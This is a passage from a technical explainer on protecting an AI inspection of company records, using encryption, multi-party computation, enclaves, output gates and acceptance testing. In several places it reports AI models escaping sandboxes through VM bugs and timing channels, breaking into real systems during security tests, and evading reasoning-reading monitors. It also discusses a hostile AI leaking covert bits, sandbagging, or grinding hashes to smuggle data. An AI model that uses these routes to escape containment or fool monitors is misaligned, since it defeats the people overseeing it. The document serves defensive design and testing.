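Even the right ciphertext can reveal more than the answer. In the toy calculation, the inspector is entitled to the answer 0 but sees the remainder 28. An inspector who knows that one of the multiplied numbers had a remainder of 7 can work out that the other had a remainder of 4. The company can hide this by adding a fresh encryption of zero with much more noise, provided that p is large enough for the extra noise.

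The company could also skip the inspection. It has the public key, so it can encrypt "compliant" and send that as the result. Fan and colleagues assume an "honest but curious" server, which tries to learn what it can but follows the instructions, whereas an inspected company might not follow them.

The inspector therefore needs proof that the company ran the agreed calculation, a property that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) calls computational integrity. The paper describes cryptographic proofs that can be checked with much less work than repeating the calculation. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the secret inputs hidden. Producing a proof usually takes far more work than the calculation it covers, a serious drawback when the calculation is already so slow.

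If the inspector runs the model instead, the company only has to prove that it decrypted the verdict correctly, which is much less work. The inspector could secretly run a different model, but the company would still release only two bits.

None of these proofs can show that the records are true. The company could publish a hash of each record at the time of its creation, and the proof could then show that the inspection used those records. This would stop the company from rewriting old records for the inspection, but not from writing false ones in the first place.

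A dishonest company could also use the inspector's reactions to work out the key. In the toy scheme, suppose the company replaces a real result with an even number x, smaller than 2p. If x is less than p, the inspector reads 0. If x is more than p, the remainder is x − p, which is odd, so the inspector reads 1. If the company can tell which the inspector read, perhaps because a visit follows, it learns whether p is above or below x. Each attempt can halve the range of possible keys, so a 1,000-bit key would take about 1,000 attempts. Similar attacks work on many practical schemes, so the inspector should change keys regularly and reject results that come without a proof.

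The verdict can still carry two stolen bits a week, even if every proof is valid. A written explanation would be riskier than it would be on an ordinary machine, because the company would have to send it without being able to read it.

### Splitting the key

To stop one person from decrypting whatever they like, the two sides can divide the secret key so that neither ever has all of it. In CKKS, a ciphertext has two parts, c₀ and c₁, and decrypting it means calculating c₀ + c₁s, where s is the secret key. If s is the sum of two shares, s₁ and s₂, then

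$$c_0 + c_1 s = c_0 + c_1 s_1 + c_1 s_2$$

The company calculates c₁s₁, adds noise to protect its share, and sends the result to the inspector. The inspector adds the other terms and reads the verdict. The company does this only for the ciphertext that comes out of the gate, so the inspector can't decrypt anything else. *The Landscape of Multi-Party Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Wong, 2025) describes schemes of this kind, which let several parties compute on their combined data without a trusted third party.

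Either side can block a verdict by refusing to use its share. The agreement can count a refusal as "unable to tell", or the two sides can give shares to five organisations and let any three of them decrypt. A single refusal then can't block a verdict, but any three holders who conspire can read everything.

| Who holds the key | Who runs the model | What encryption hides | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
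| Inspector | Company | The weights, from the company | The company sends a false result |
| Company | Inspector | The records, from the inspector | The company misreports the verdict |
| Both, in shares | A cloud provider | The weights and records, from the provider | The provider runs something else, or one side refuses to decrypt |

### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation splits the data among several computers. Each holds a share of every number, and they calculate together without any of them having access to the numbers themselves.

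Suppose the company's secret is 5 and the inspector's is 2. The company picks a random line that has the value 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 3x, and gives the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3 to three servers, one value each. The inspector does the same with 2 + 4x. Each server then adds or multiplies the two numbers it received.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Value at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
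| Company's line | 8 | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| Inspector's line | 6 | 10 | 14 | 2 |
| Sum | 14 | 21 | 28 | 7 |
| Product | 48 | 110 | 196 | 10 |

The sums lie on a new line, and any two of them determine its value at zero, which is 7. The products lie on a parabola, so all three are needed to find its value at zero: 3 × 48 − 3 × 110 + 196 = 10. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed prime number, like the hours on a clock, so one server's share reveals nothing about the secret.

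The servers can add without communicating, but after each multiplication they exchange messages to turn the curve back into a line. Otherwise, repeated multiplication would soon produce a curve that takes more points to determine than there are servers. A language model needs billions of multiplications. The servers can handle many of them in one exchange, but Fan and colleagues still identify communication as one of the main sources of overhead in running language models this way.

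With three servers that follow the instructions, the secrecy doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard, so one server could not recover the data even with unlimited computing power. But any two servers can recover everything by combining their shares. If the company runs one and the inspector runs another, the third has to belong to somebody neither side can persuade to collude. Cryptographers also have methods for two parties alone, but those depend on hard problems.

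Multi-party computation suits small, exact calculations, such as checking whether payments to a list of accounts exceed a limit. Shumailov and colleagues suggest having a model write such calculations, then running them under the cryptographic protocol.

### Keys and programs that reveal only one answer

In functional encryption, the holder of a master key issues a more limited key that works for only one function f. Anyone who applies that key to an encrypted x learns f(x) and nothing else about x. In the inspector case, f would be the model followed by the gate, so the inspector could use the key to get a verdict directly from a week's encrypted records.

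Whoever holds the master key can decrypt all the records, so the company would want to hold it. But whoever issues the key for f normally has to know f, and the inspector doesn't want the company to see the model. The two sides could issue keys jointly, though this would add overhead. Efficient schemes exist for simple functions such as weighted sums, but a language model is far too complex for them.

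Obfuscation scrambles a program so that people can run it without learning how it works. They can read its output without a key, unlike the output of homomorphic encryption. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can hide everything about every program. Cryptographers have since proposed methods with a weaker guarantee: if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody can tell their scrambled versions apart. These methods are far too slow to run a language model.

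Obfuscation also doesn't limit how often somebody runs the program. Suppose the company gave the inspector a scrambled program that contained the week's records and answered any question with two bits. The inspector could ask 64 questions in an afternoon and obtain a 128-bit key.

A one-time program could be run on only one input. *One-Time Programs* gives the example of a document protected by one of 10,000 possible passwords. A thief can try them all if the document is encrypted in the ordinary way, but a one-time program checks a single guess and then stops working.

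Software alone can't limit how many guesses a thief makes, because the thief can copy the file before the first guess and run a new copy for each later one. The usual solution is a memory chip that holds two keys for each bit of the input, one for 0 and one for 1. When the user asks for one of them, the chip releases it and erases the other. The program is encrypted, and the released keys unlock only the calculation for that one input. The chip is much simpler than a secure processor, but it still has to resist somebody who can take it apart.

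### Christiano's encrypted box

Paul Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed homomorphic encryption for a harder problem, getting useful work from an AI that is smarter than people and may be hostile to them. The operators would encrypt the AI's code and run it far from the secret key. Its task would be to design a new AI that is provably safe. After a fixed time, the operators would destroy the original AI and keep only its encrypted answer. A checking program, also running under encryption, would test the design, and the operators would decrypt one bit to see whether it had passed. If it had, they would run the new AI under encryption and decrypt only its output.

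Christiano argued that the AI couldn't affect the world through the computer's heat or radio waves. If it could, an observer could tell an encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. One reader suggested that the AI might send Morse code by pausing. The reply was that an encrypted calculation can't pause, since the computer does the same work whatever the AI is doing.

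Most of the objections were about the answer. One reader thought that checking a finished AI from a hostile designer would be harder than building a safe one. Christiano agreed that the check was the weak point. Another reader noted that even one bit gives the AI some control if the operators need that bit to be 1. The AI could fail on purpose in the hope that they would try again with a similar AI and more resources. If a problem has several correct solutions, the AI can also influence people by choosing among them. A thousand equally good solutions would let it convey about ten bits.

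Others worried that someone with the key might decrypt a rejected answer out of curiosity. Christiano hoped that the operators could destroy the original key and keep a limited one that worked only on approved answers, which is close to functional encryption. A reader who preferred an ordinary sandbox pointed out that simple access checks are easier to get right than new encryption software. A superintelligent AI might also solve the mathematical problem that the encryption relies on.

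The program would also run slowly, because hiding which memory location it uses requires the computer to process every location each time. Christiano estimated in the discussion that the encryption of the time would make a program a couple of billion times slower, and hoped that better methods would reduce this to about 100 times. He also appears to have written a much later comment, in which he defended the cryptography but no longer endorsed the proposal.

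In the inspector case, nobody has to prove that a new AI is safe, which is the hardest part of the plan. The gate only has to produce one of four codes. But the model can still output a false code, and encryption makes it harder for either side to find out why.

### How slow encrypted models are

Encrypted computation has quickly become faster. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports running BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, in 24.6 seconds on one A100 GPU, compared with about ten minutes for an earlier system. It also reports running the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B on a prompt with 128 encrypted tokens.

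For text generation, *Cachemir* (2026) keeps the KV cache encrypted between tokens. In most systems, though, the server sends each encrypted result back to the key holder, who decrypts it, picks the next token and returns it. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026), Kanpak and Unat had the server choose every token under encryption, so the key holder can stay offline until the end. They used GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters). For multi-party computation, *FESC* (2026) cites a system called PUMA, described in its title as secure inference of LLaMA-7B "in five minutes".

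For comparison, an ordinary H100 has to read about 16 gigabytes of weights to produce one token with Llama-3-8B. This takes about 5 milliseconds at the H100's listed memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second (You et al.). The enclave estimate below adds the slowdowns that Asad and Grunseid measured on a newer GPU.

| Method | Model and hardware | Job | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection (estimate) | Llama-3-8B, one H100 | One new token | 0.005 seconds |
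| Enclave (estimate) | Llama-3-8B, one H100 | One new token | 0.005–0.008 seconds |
| *Cachemir* | Llama-3-8B, GPU | One new token | Under 100 seconds |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, one H100 | One new token, chosen under encryption | 544 seconds, after 4,630 for the prompt |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one H100 | Reading 128 tokens | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, eight H100s | Reading 128 tokens | 25.3 seconds |
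| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one H100 | Reading 128 tokens | 366.4 seconds |

Encryption makes Llama-3-8B about 20,000 times slower, at 100 seconds per token. All the Llama results use unencrypted weights, so they apply to the version in which the inspector runs the model. Encrypting the weights as well would take more memory and replace many multiplications with slower ones.

Large matrix multiplications take most of the time. In the *MOAI* (2026) timings for one layer of Llama-3-8B, the three largest multiplications take about three-quarters of the total and bootstrapping takes 14%. Choosing the next token from 128,256 possibilities adds 2.5 seconds at the end.

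CKKS can only add and multiply, so developers also have to replace functions such as square roots and exponentials with polynomials. Each polynomial is accurate only within a certain range. Fan and colleagues chose the ranges from sample texts and added safety margins, because unusual text can produce values outside them. A company might try to cause a wrong verdict by writing records that push values out of range.

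A weekly inspection could still use these systems for some jobs. At 94.5 seconds per 128-token passage, eight H100s working separately could read about 51,000 passages in a week, or 6.5 million tokens. That might be enough to check short messages for forbidden instructions, if a model with eight billion parameters is good enough. The inspection wouldn't reveal a breach that becomes clear only when somebody compares records from different passages.

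It also leaves no time for the model to reason in writing before it answers. Two thousand tokens of reasoning at 100 seconds each would take more than two days per question. If the key holder had to pick each token, they would also see all the reasoning. An inspector with the key would learn far more than two bits about the records, and a company with the key would learn what the model was looking for. Kanpak and Unat's method avoids this exposure, but even with their much smaller model, 2,000 tokens would take more than 12 days.

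### The hard problems underneath

CKKS relies on a problem called ring learning with errors. Choose a secret polynomial s and a random polynomial a, and publish a together with

$$b = a \cdot s + e$$

where e is a polynomial with small random coefficients and all the arithmetic wraps around at fixed limits. Without e, anyone could find s with ordinary algebra, just as anyone could find p in the toy scheme without noise. The assumption is that nobody can tell pairs like (a, b) from completely random ones in a reasonable amount of computing time. Bootstrapping usually requires a second assumption, that it is safe to publish the secret key encrypted under itself.

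Nobody has proved either assumption. Cryptographers trust them mainly because many people have looked for good attacks without finding any. Such a search can miss one, as an AI model showed in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much faster attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that experts had reviewed for two years. The model took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) notes that HAWK's designers then withdrew it from the US standards process.

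HAWK and CKKS both use lattices, which *Summary of the HAWK attack* describes as endlessly repeating grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, but their security depends on different problems. To break HAWK, an attacker has to recover a tidy description of a grid from a scrambled one. The model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's particular grid that makes this easier. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The work still grows exponentially with the size of the key, so doubling the key size would restore the original security. Anthropic says the attack doesn't affect lattice cryptography in general, so the attack gives no direct reason to think that CKKS is broken.

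The model's attack does weaken the argument that a scheme is secure because attempts to break it have failed. The model found the attack by combining and extending methods that experts already knew, and similar searches of other schemes now cost fairly little to run. *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, had already criticised a similar argument for the security of ML-KEM, a lattice-based encryption standard. That argument relied on the lack of known attacks and on a proof about what happens as keys grow without limit, but such a proof doesn't show whether a particular key size is safe. If researchers found a partial attack on ring learning with errors, users could choose larger keys, but this would make encrypted models even slower.

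Larger keys would not protect data that somebody has already copied. People can stop accepting signatures from a broken scheme, but they can't stop anyone who kept old ciphertexts from reading them once the encryption is broken. The company could store the inspector's encrypted weights for twenty years and wait for a better attack, and the inspector could do the same with the company's records. In the three-server method, one server's shares stay useless however good the attacks become, so the method avoids this risk, but only if no two servers ever combine what they kept.

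## Choosing, combining and testing the protections

Cryptography can protect the inspector's model even from someone who takes the server apart, but it makes the model thousands of times slower. An enclave slows the model much less, but a $159 device in the memory slots can defeat the enclave. Which protections are worth using depends on who might be hostile.

In the table below, "yes" means a protection stops that party's main attack if the protection's assumptions hold. "Partly" means some routes stay open, such as timing signals or a false result. The overheads come from tests on different jobs and machines, so they are only a rough guide.

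| Protection | Workload author | Host operator | Other users | Physical intruder | Recipient | What it assumes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow release gate | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Nothing leaves by another route | A short program, and a wait until Monday |
| Operating-system labels | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | A correct kernel and policy | From almost nothing (HiStar's virus scan) to 43% (Flume's web pages) |
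| Capabilities | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | A correct kernel, and no reference that is too broad | Mainly the work of adapting software |
| Dedicated server with no network | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No forgotten cable or nearby receiver | A server that is idle most of the week |
| Enclave alone | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | A processor without unpatched flaws | 1–39% of a GPU's throughput |
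| Enclave with a sandbox and gate | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | The same, plus a correct sandbox and gate | From 6% to about double the time (2cVM) |
| Guarded room | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Neither side can enter alone | Guards, cameras and joint repairs |
| Homomorphic encryption | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | A hard mathematical problem, and a key kept safe elsewhere | About 20,000 times slower |
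| Three-server computation | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No two servers collude | Heavy traffic between servers |

### Rules of choice

The workload author's column contains no "yes" because a hostile model can always put a message in the answer it is allowed to give. Every arrangement therefore needs both a gate and a mechanism that forces the workload to use it.

If the data's owner runs the machine and nobody else has secrets on it, labels or capabilities may be enough. Suppose a hospital runs a downloaded model on its own patient notes and sends outside researchers one agreed figure a month. If the researchers trust the hospital to report the figure honestly, neither side needs protection from the hospital's administrators. The hospital can spend its money on a dedicated server and a carefully written policy.

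An enclave alone suits someone who rents a machine to run a program they trust on their own data. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* warns that a confidential virtual machine doesn't protect against malicious software that the model's provider put in it, an application that logs what users type, or a dishonest administrator of the key server.

If both the workload and the host are suspect, the enclave also needs a sandbox and a gate on its output. If the host's operator can also physically open the machine, the choice between a guarded room and cryptography usually depends on the size of the calculation. Three servers can use cryptography to check whether a list of payments exceeds a limit, but a large model that has to compare thousands of pages needs the guarded room.

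Keeping fewer secrets can also make protection easier. If the inspector's model and prompt were public, the company would have no reason to steal them. However, it could test altered records on them beforehand, and the inspector would still have to protect the verdict.

### A layered design for the inspection

The inspector and the company face every party in the table except other users, whom they can keep off the server. They could combine the protections like this:

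1. The server stands in a room that neither side can enter alone. The two sides install the host's software together and remove remote login.
2. A confidential virtual machine runs the model through a loader that both sides have read. The loader gives the model no clock, log or network connection.
3. The inspector checks the attestation and sends the key to the weights over a temporary link. The two sides unplug this link before any records arrive.
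4. The records enter through an inward data diode.
5. The model passes its code to the gate, which runs under seL4 on a small computer in the same room, with a processor from a different manufacturer.
6. The gate sends one encrypted 16-byte message at nine on Monday. Outside the room, the company's own equipment blocks anything longer or at any other time.

The next table takes the failures one at a time and assumes that everything else works.

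| What fails | What happens | Does the design hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The model is hostile | It can leak two bits a week and give false verdicts | For the records, yes; for the verdict, no |
| The model takes over its virtual machine | It can still send messages only to the gate | Yes |
| The gate has a bug that the model can exploit | The model can fill the message with 128 bits of its choice | Partly: a whole encryption key could leave each week |
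| Somebody leaves a network cable in the server | The loader gives the model no way to use it | Yes |
| Researchers publish a new flaw in the processor | The company cannot use the flaw without controlling the host's software | Yes, unless specially written records can trigger it |
| Someone gets into the room alone | They can fit a device to the memory or replace the gate | No: seals and cameras can only reveal it afterwards |
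| An administrator releases the key to the weights | The company can read any encrypted copy of the weights it has kept | For the records, yes; for the model, no |

The room and the key server are the weak points. The inspector can require two people to approve each release of the key, and both sides can agree to replace the server if anyone breaks a seal.

### Layers that fail together

A second layer adds little protection if one fault can defeat both layers. If the model and the gate ran in two confidential virtual machines on one AMD server, a flaw like Mior could expose both. TEE.fail and DDRop each defeat both memory encryption and attestation with one device. A single kernel bug can defeat a label policy, a sandbox and a gate that all rely on the same Linux kernel.

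Separate virtual machines also share hardware. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* describes tests in which OpenAI told its strongest models to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped through a series of bugs in small virtual machines. Others manipulated hardware timing to communicate between machines that were supposed to be isolated.

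A monitor can share a weakness with the model it watches. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a security test, Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught the incident. Those that read the model's reasoning after the event would have missed it, because they accepted the reasoning that the model's surroundings were simulated. Separate monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. In the inspection, a monitor should therefore look at what the workload does and give little weight to its explanations.

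### Tests that were supposed to be offline

That incident began with a configuration mistake. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests of hacking skill in environments built by an outside company, Irregular. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did. Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The first incident dated from April, but neither company noticed until July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs.

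Even that review was incomplete, because the AI agents used to search the records missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The runs included a fourth incident, from January. A search of about 481 million records then found no others as serious.

OpenAI's models had internet access in Irregular's environment too. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of them broke into a real website that happened to have the same name as the test's fictional target. Irregular paused the tests and added safeguards, and OpenAI promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on isolation, monitoring and stopping rules.

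In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a stricter network for the company's own research, with controls designed so that a single break-in would not open a route to the internet. On September 20, a model in training got out through a gap in the filter on the domain name service, which turns website names into addresses. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI had assumed in its written safety argument that the model could not reach the live internet. The run failed to stop automatically, and people stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

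Both developers now use more layers and test them more often. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to allow no internet access by default, permit a connection only to the model, and verify the configuration before every evaluation. OpenAI added blocking at two independent layers after the September incident. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes inside virtual machines, which are themselves inside a network perimeter, and teams of models that continually try to get out.

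These companies had skilled staff and good reasons to keep the environments sealed, yet they trusted barriers that had gaps. The inspector and the company have less reason to trust each other's assurances that a barrier works.

### An acceptance test

The two sides should test the whole arrangement before the first real record enters the room. Each step has limits.

**Listing every outward path.** The list should start from the equipment, including each cable, radio, management port, clock signal and power sensor, because a design document lists only what its author remembered. Supporting services need particular care. After an earlier escape in July, OpenAI had kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's testing agents found flaws in almost every one of these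 services, which gave the agents limited internet access. OpenAI still needs some outside connections for monitoring and testing, but a weekly inspection can run without them. Once the temporary link is unplugged, the gate's message should be the only outward path on the list, though the list cannot include a channel that nobody has thought of.

**Testers can plant marked data and look for it outside.** They put unique random strings in a set of test records and in the prompt, run a complete inspection, and search the network traffic, logs, disks and backups. A workload that isn't malicious won't deliberately leak the strings, so the testers should also run one written to leak them. To catch encoded strings as well, they should run the inspection twice, with records that differ only in the marked strings and should produce the same verdict. The code, the length of the message and the time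 of sending should be identical in both runs.

Clean test results cannot rule out a rare leak. A workload that leaks in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without a leak, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. This calculation assumes that the workload cannot distinguish a trial from a real inspection.

**A test from inside can check that forbidden connections fail.** The tester replaces the workload with a program that has the same permissions and tries every route on the list. The test also needs a receiver outside, because a message can get out even when no reply comes back. The tester then opens one route on purpose to confirm that the test detects it, because a broken test program would otherwise make the barrier look perfect.

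Anthropic also recommends having the model under test look for a way out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The company should use a different model for this, because a hostile one could find a way out and not report it. Failed attempts show only that these testers found no way out in the time they had. In July, OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, which a check of the settings would not have revealed.

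**Verify the attestation against independently built software.** Each side compares the measurement in the report with its own reproducible build. The testers then give the key server reports that it should refuse:

- one from an enclave with a single changed byte in the loader
- one from a chip that is not on the list
- one with out-of-date firmware
- one with debugging switched on
- an old report replayed with last week's random number

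If the key server accepts any of these, the inspection cannot start. Even if it refuses them all, the agreed software could still contain a mistake that both sides missed, or someone could have stolen the chip's signing key.

The testers should check how the system handles failure and restart by crashing the model, filling the disk, stopping the clock and cutting the power halfway through a run. If the server fails, the gate should send "unable to tell" at the usual time. After a restart, the testers should search for the marked strings again and confirm that the gate still has a record of whether it has already sent this week's verdict. Otherwise, anyone who could restart the gate or restore an old copy of its disk could obtain extra verdicts.

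Controls that stop a run need the same treatment, as the September incident showed. OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. If that system goes down, it blocks all requests to the models it covers until it recovers, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Testers can try each failure separately, but there are far too many combinations to try them all.

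**Retesting after updates.** New firmware, a new model or a replaced cable can invalidate any of these results. The two sides should run the full test after every change and a short version before each inspection. The side that made the change should not be the only one to test it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood Research, which had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, had not verified the company's fixes. Repeated tests don't cover the days in between, so it helps to choose some test dates at random and to record traffic on the outgoing cable continuously.

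### Evidence from each run

An acceptance test uses invented records, but a regulator may also want evidence of what a model did on a real job. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a system designed for the "regulatory sandboxes" that the European Union's AI Act requires, in which companies try out AI systems under official supervision. The system runs an AI agent on an Intel TDX server with an NVIDIA H100, so regulators can check the agent's actions without receiving its weights.

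In KNOX, a planner model reads the user's request before the agent opens any outside material. It lists the tool calls the job should need. KNOX combines this list with the permitted system calls, the relevant privacy laws and the conditions for stopping, and the enclave signs the result. A second model, the executor, then does the work. A reference monitor checks each tool call the executor proposes against the list, and blocks it unless the tool, the details and the position in the sequence all match. Linux filters restrict what a tool can do once it is running. A third model assesses whether the law allows each disclosure of personal data.

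KNOX records every action and decision in a chain of hashes:

$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, seq_i \,\|\, m_i)$$

Here mᵢ is the hash of record i, seqᵢ is its position, and the double bars mean joining the values. Each link depends on all the earlier ones, so removing, changing or reordering a record changes the last value. The processor signs that value together with a hash of the chain's structure. Several regulators can then each check all the records without trusting the developer or one another.

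Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with three executor models on simulated versions of 40 services, such as Gmail and Slack. The checks on tool calls and stopping conditions made no errors, as expected from an exact comparison, but this doesn't show that the planner's list was sensible. The monitor alone stopped only 74 of 100 attempts to make forbidden system calls, because it cannot observe what happens inside a running tool. With the filters, KNOX stopped all 100.

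The legal judge was less reliable. It blocked every unlawful disclosure by two of the executors but only 81.8% of those by the third, and it allowed between 90% and 96% of the lawful ones. KNOX added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the enclave's overhead.

The signed report doesn't prove that KNOX installed the Linux filters. Duddu and colleagues suggest adding the filters to the measurement, but have not done so. KNOX also leaves side channels open, and its threat model excludes physical attacks. Its fixed list of allowed actions would block a harmless step that the planner had not foreseen. Duddu and colleagues accept this because the share of blocked actions is useful to a regulator.

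The inspector and the company would need to make other changes too. KNOX assumes that the planner and executor are public models from trusted sources. A hostile planner could put a leak in the list, and the monitor would approve it. Like Airlock's ledger, the record of actions should stay closed unless there is a dispute. Even the last hash could leak data, because a hostile model that could calculate it might try a million harmless variations of its actions and pick one that sets about 20 bits of the hash to values of its choice. To prevent this, the gate can mix in a random number of its own before anyone publishes the hash.

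KNOX's record covers the agent's actions, but the memory of the program that runs the model can still change after the enclave starts. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with EVOLVE, a system that checks the program's writes to memory, apart from those to temporary local variables, and its jumps to addresses chosen while it runs. The signed report then shows whether the requested calculation produced the output without interference. With EVOLVE, a decision tree took 1.07 times as long to run and a small neural network 2.13 times as long. Zero-knowledge proofs, which need no trusted processor, are far slower. In one earlier system, proving how a simple statistical model had been trained took 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training. EVOLVE's tests did not include a large language model,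 so the slowdown for the inspector's model is unknown.
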